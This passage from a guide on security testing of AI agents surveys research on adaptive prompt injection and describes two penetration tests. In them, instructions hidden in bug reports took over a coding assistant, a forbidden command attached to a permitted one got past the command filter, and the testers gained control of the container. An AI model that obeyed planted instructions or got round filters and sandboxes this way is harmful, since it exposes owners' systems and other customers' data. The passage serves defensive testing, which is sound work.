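The bound also assumes that future attempts resemble the tested ones, but attackers look for attempts that work. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that a program revised after each result. Several defences with low failure rates against the fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against the revised ones. The 50% figure comes from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so it isn't a typical rate, but it shows that the fixed attacks missed weaknesses that the revised ones exploited.

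Fixed attacks can also make a useless control look good. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so almost any defence would have seemed to work. Testers need a run without the control for comparison.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. If the attempts were spread evenly across the models, about a hundred succeeded against even the most resistant one. Newer models resist better, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) reports that a stronger automated attacker could reliably mislead models previously considered robust.

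There is much less evidence about determined attacks on fixed rules. Toyoda and colleagues found only one published adaptive test of a policy-based monitor, which used a single attack template against Progent and failed to break it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a tougher test in which the attacker knows the policy. Testers also measure how much legitimate work can still be completed and how often the system requires approval. An attacker who knew the accounts agent's payment rule would probably target the supplier records it relies on.

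### What two penetration tests found

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two tests their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Both products had gone through stricter development and review than is usual for open-source agents.

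The first was an assistant that read bug reports and proposed fixes. A developer started it by tagging a report and could review the changes it proposed. Someone with permission only to file reports could plant instructions in one. The assistant read the report's raw text, which can contain passages that the web page doesn't display, so a developer could tag a report without seeing the instructions. The product's team had treated the tag as consent to anything the assistant then did.

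The assistant could run only commands on a permitted list, which its developers had based on commands that agents often used in benchmark tests. The list failed because it limited which programs the assistant could start, but not everything those programs could do. Some permitted programs have little-known features that start other programs, and the developers had blocked only some of these features. The filter also did not check for forbidden commands once it recognised a permitted one, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one.

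The testers gained control of the container, the isolated environment where the assistant ran. From there they could contact outside servers and reach stored copies of other projects' code.

The second product let customers build their own agents. Two of its tools ran any Python code a customer supplied, and one had a debugging page that ran it without involving the model, so the model couldn't refuse. The container didn't restrict outgoing connections, and it kept data between sessions, which could have exposed one customer's files to another.

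Existing security monitoring raised no alarm because the activity came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. Two products tested in 2025 are too few to show how common such weaknesses are. But most of the failures were in the command filter, the containers and the monitoring, and a better model would not fix those.

Testers of the accounts agent should likewise start with the least access an attacker could have, by submitting an invoice as a supplier. They should then assume the model has been fooled, run their own script inside the sandbox and try to reach an outside server. They should also check whether the security staff notice.

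### When to test again

A test result applies only to the version the company tested. Srivastava proposes recording each result with the exact configuration, an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, so that a change cancels only the results that depend on the changed part. Nobody has yet tested whether this method leads to better decisions, but it would spare a company from repeating every test after every edit. For the accounts agent, five kinds of change should trigger a new test:

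| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new model may respond differently to the same prompt and the same attacks. | Planted instructions, overstepping and refusals of permitted work |
| Prompt | A new rule may conflict with an old one or make the agent too cautious. | The same cases, in both halves of each pair |
| Tool | An update may add a function or send data somewhere new. | The tool's scopes and gateway rules, and sequences that include it |
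| Permission | Actions that used to fail may now succeed. | Every forbidden request that the old permission blocked |
| Data source | Outsiders may have a new place to plant text. | Attacks through that source, and the labels on its data |

Changing the model invalidates earlier tests of the whole agent, because the new model may find a route that the old one never tried. Direct tests of the payment service's rule for comparing account numbers remain valid, because that rule doesn't depend on the model.

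Some changes happen without the company's knowledge, such as an update on a supplier's server, so the company should also repeat the main tests on a fixed schedule. Between full tests, it can check daily that each control still works by sending a harmless request that the control must refuse.
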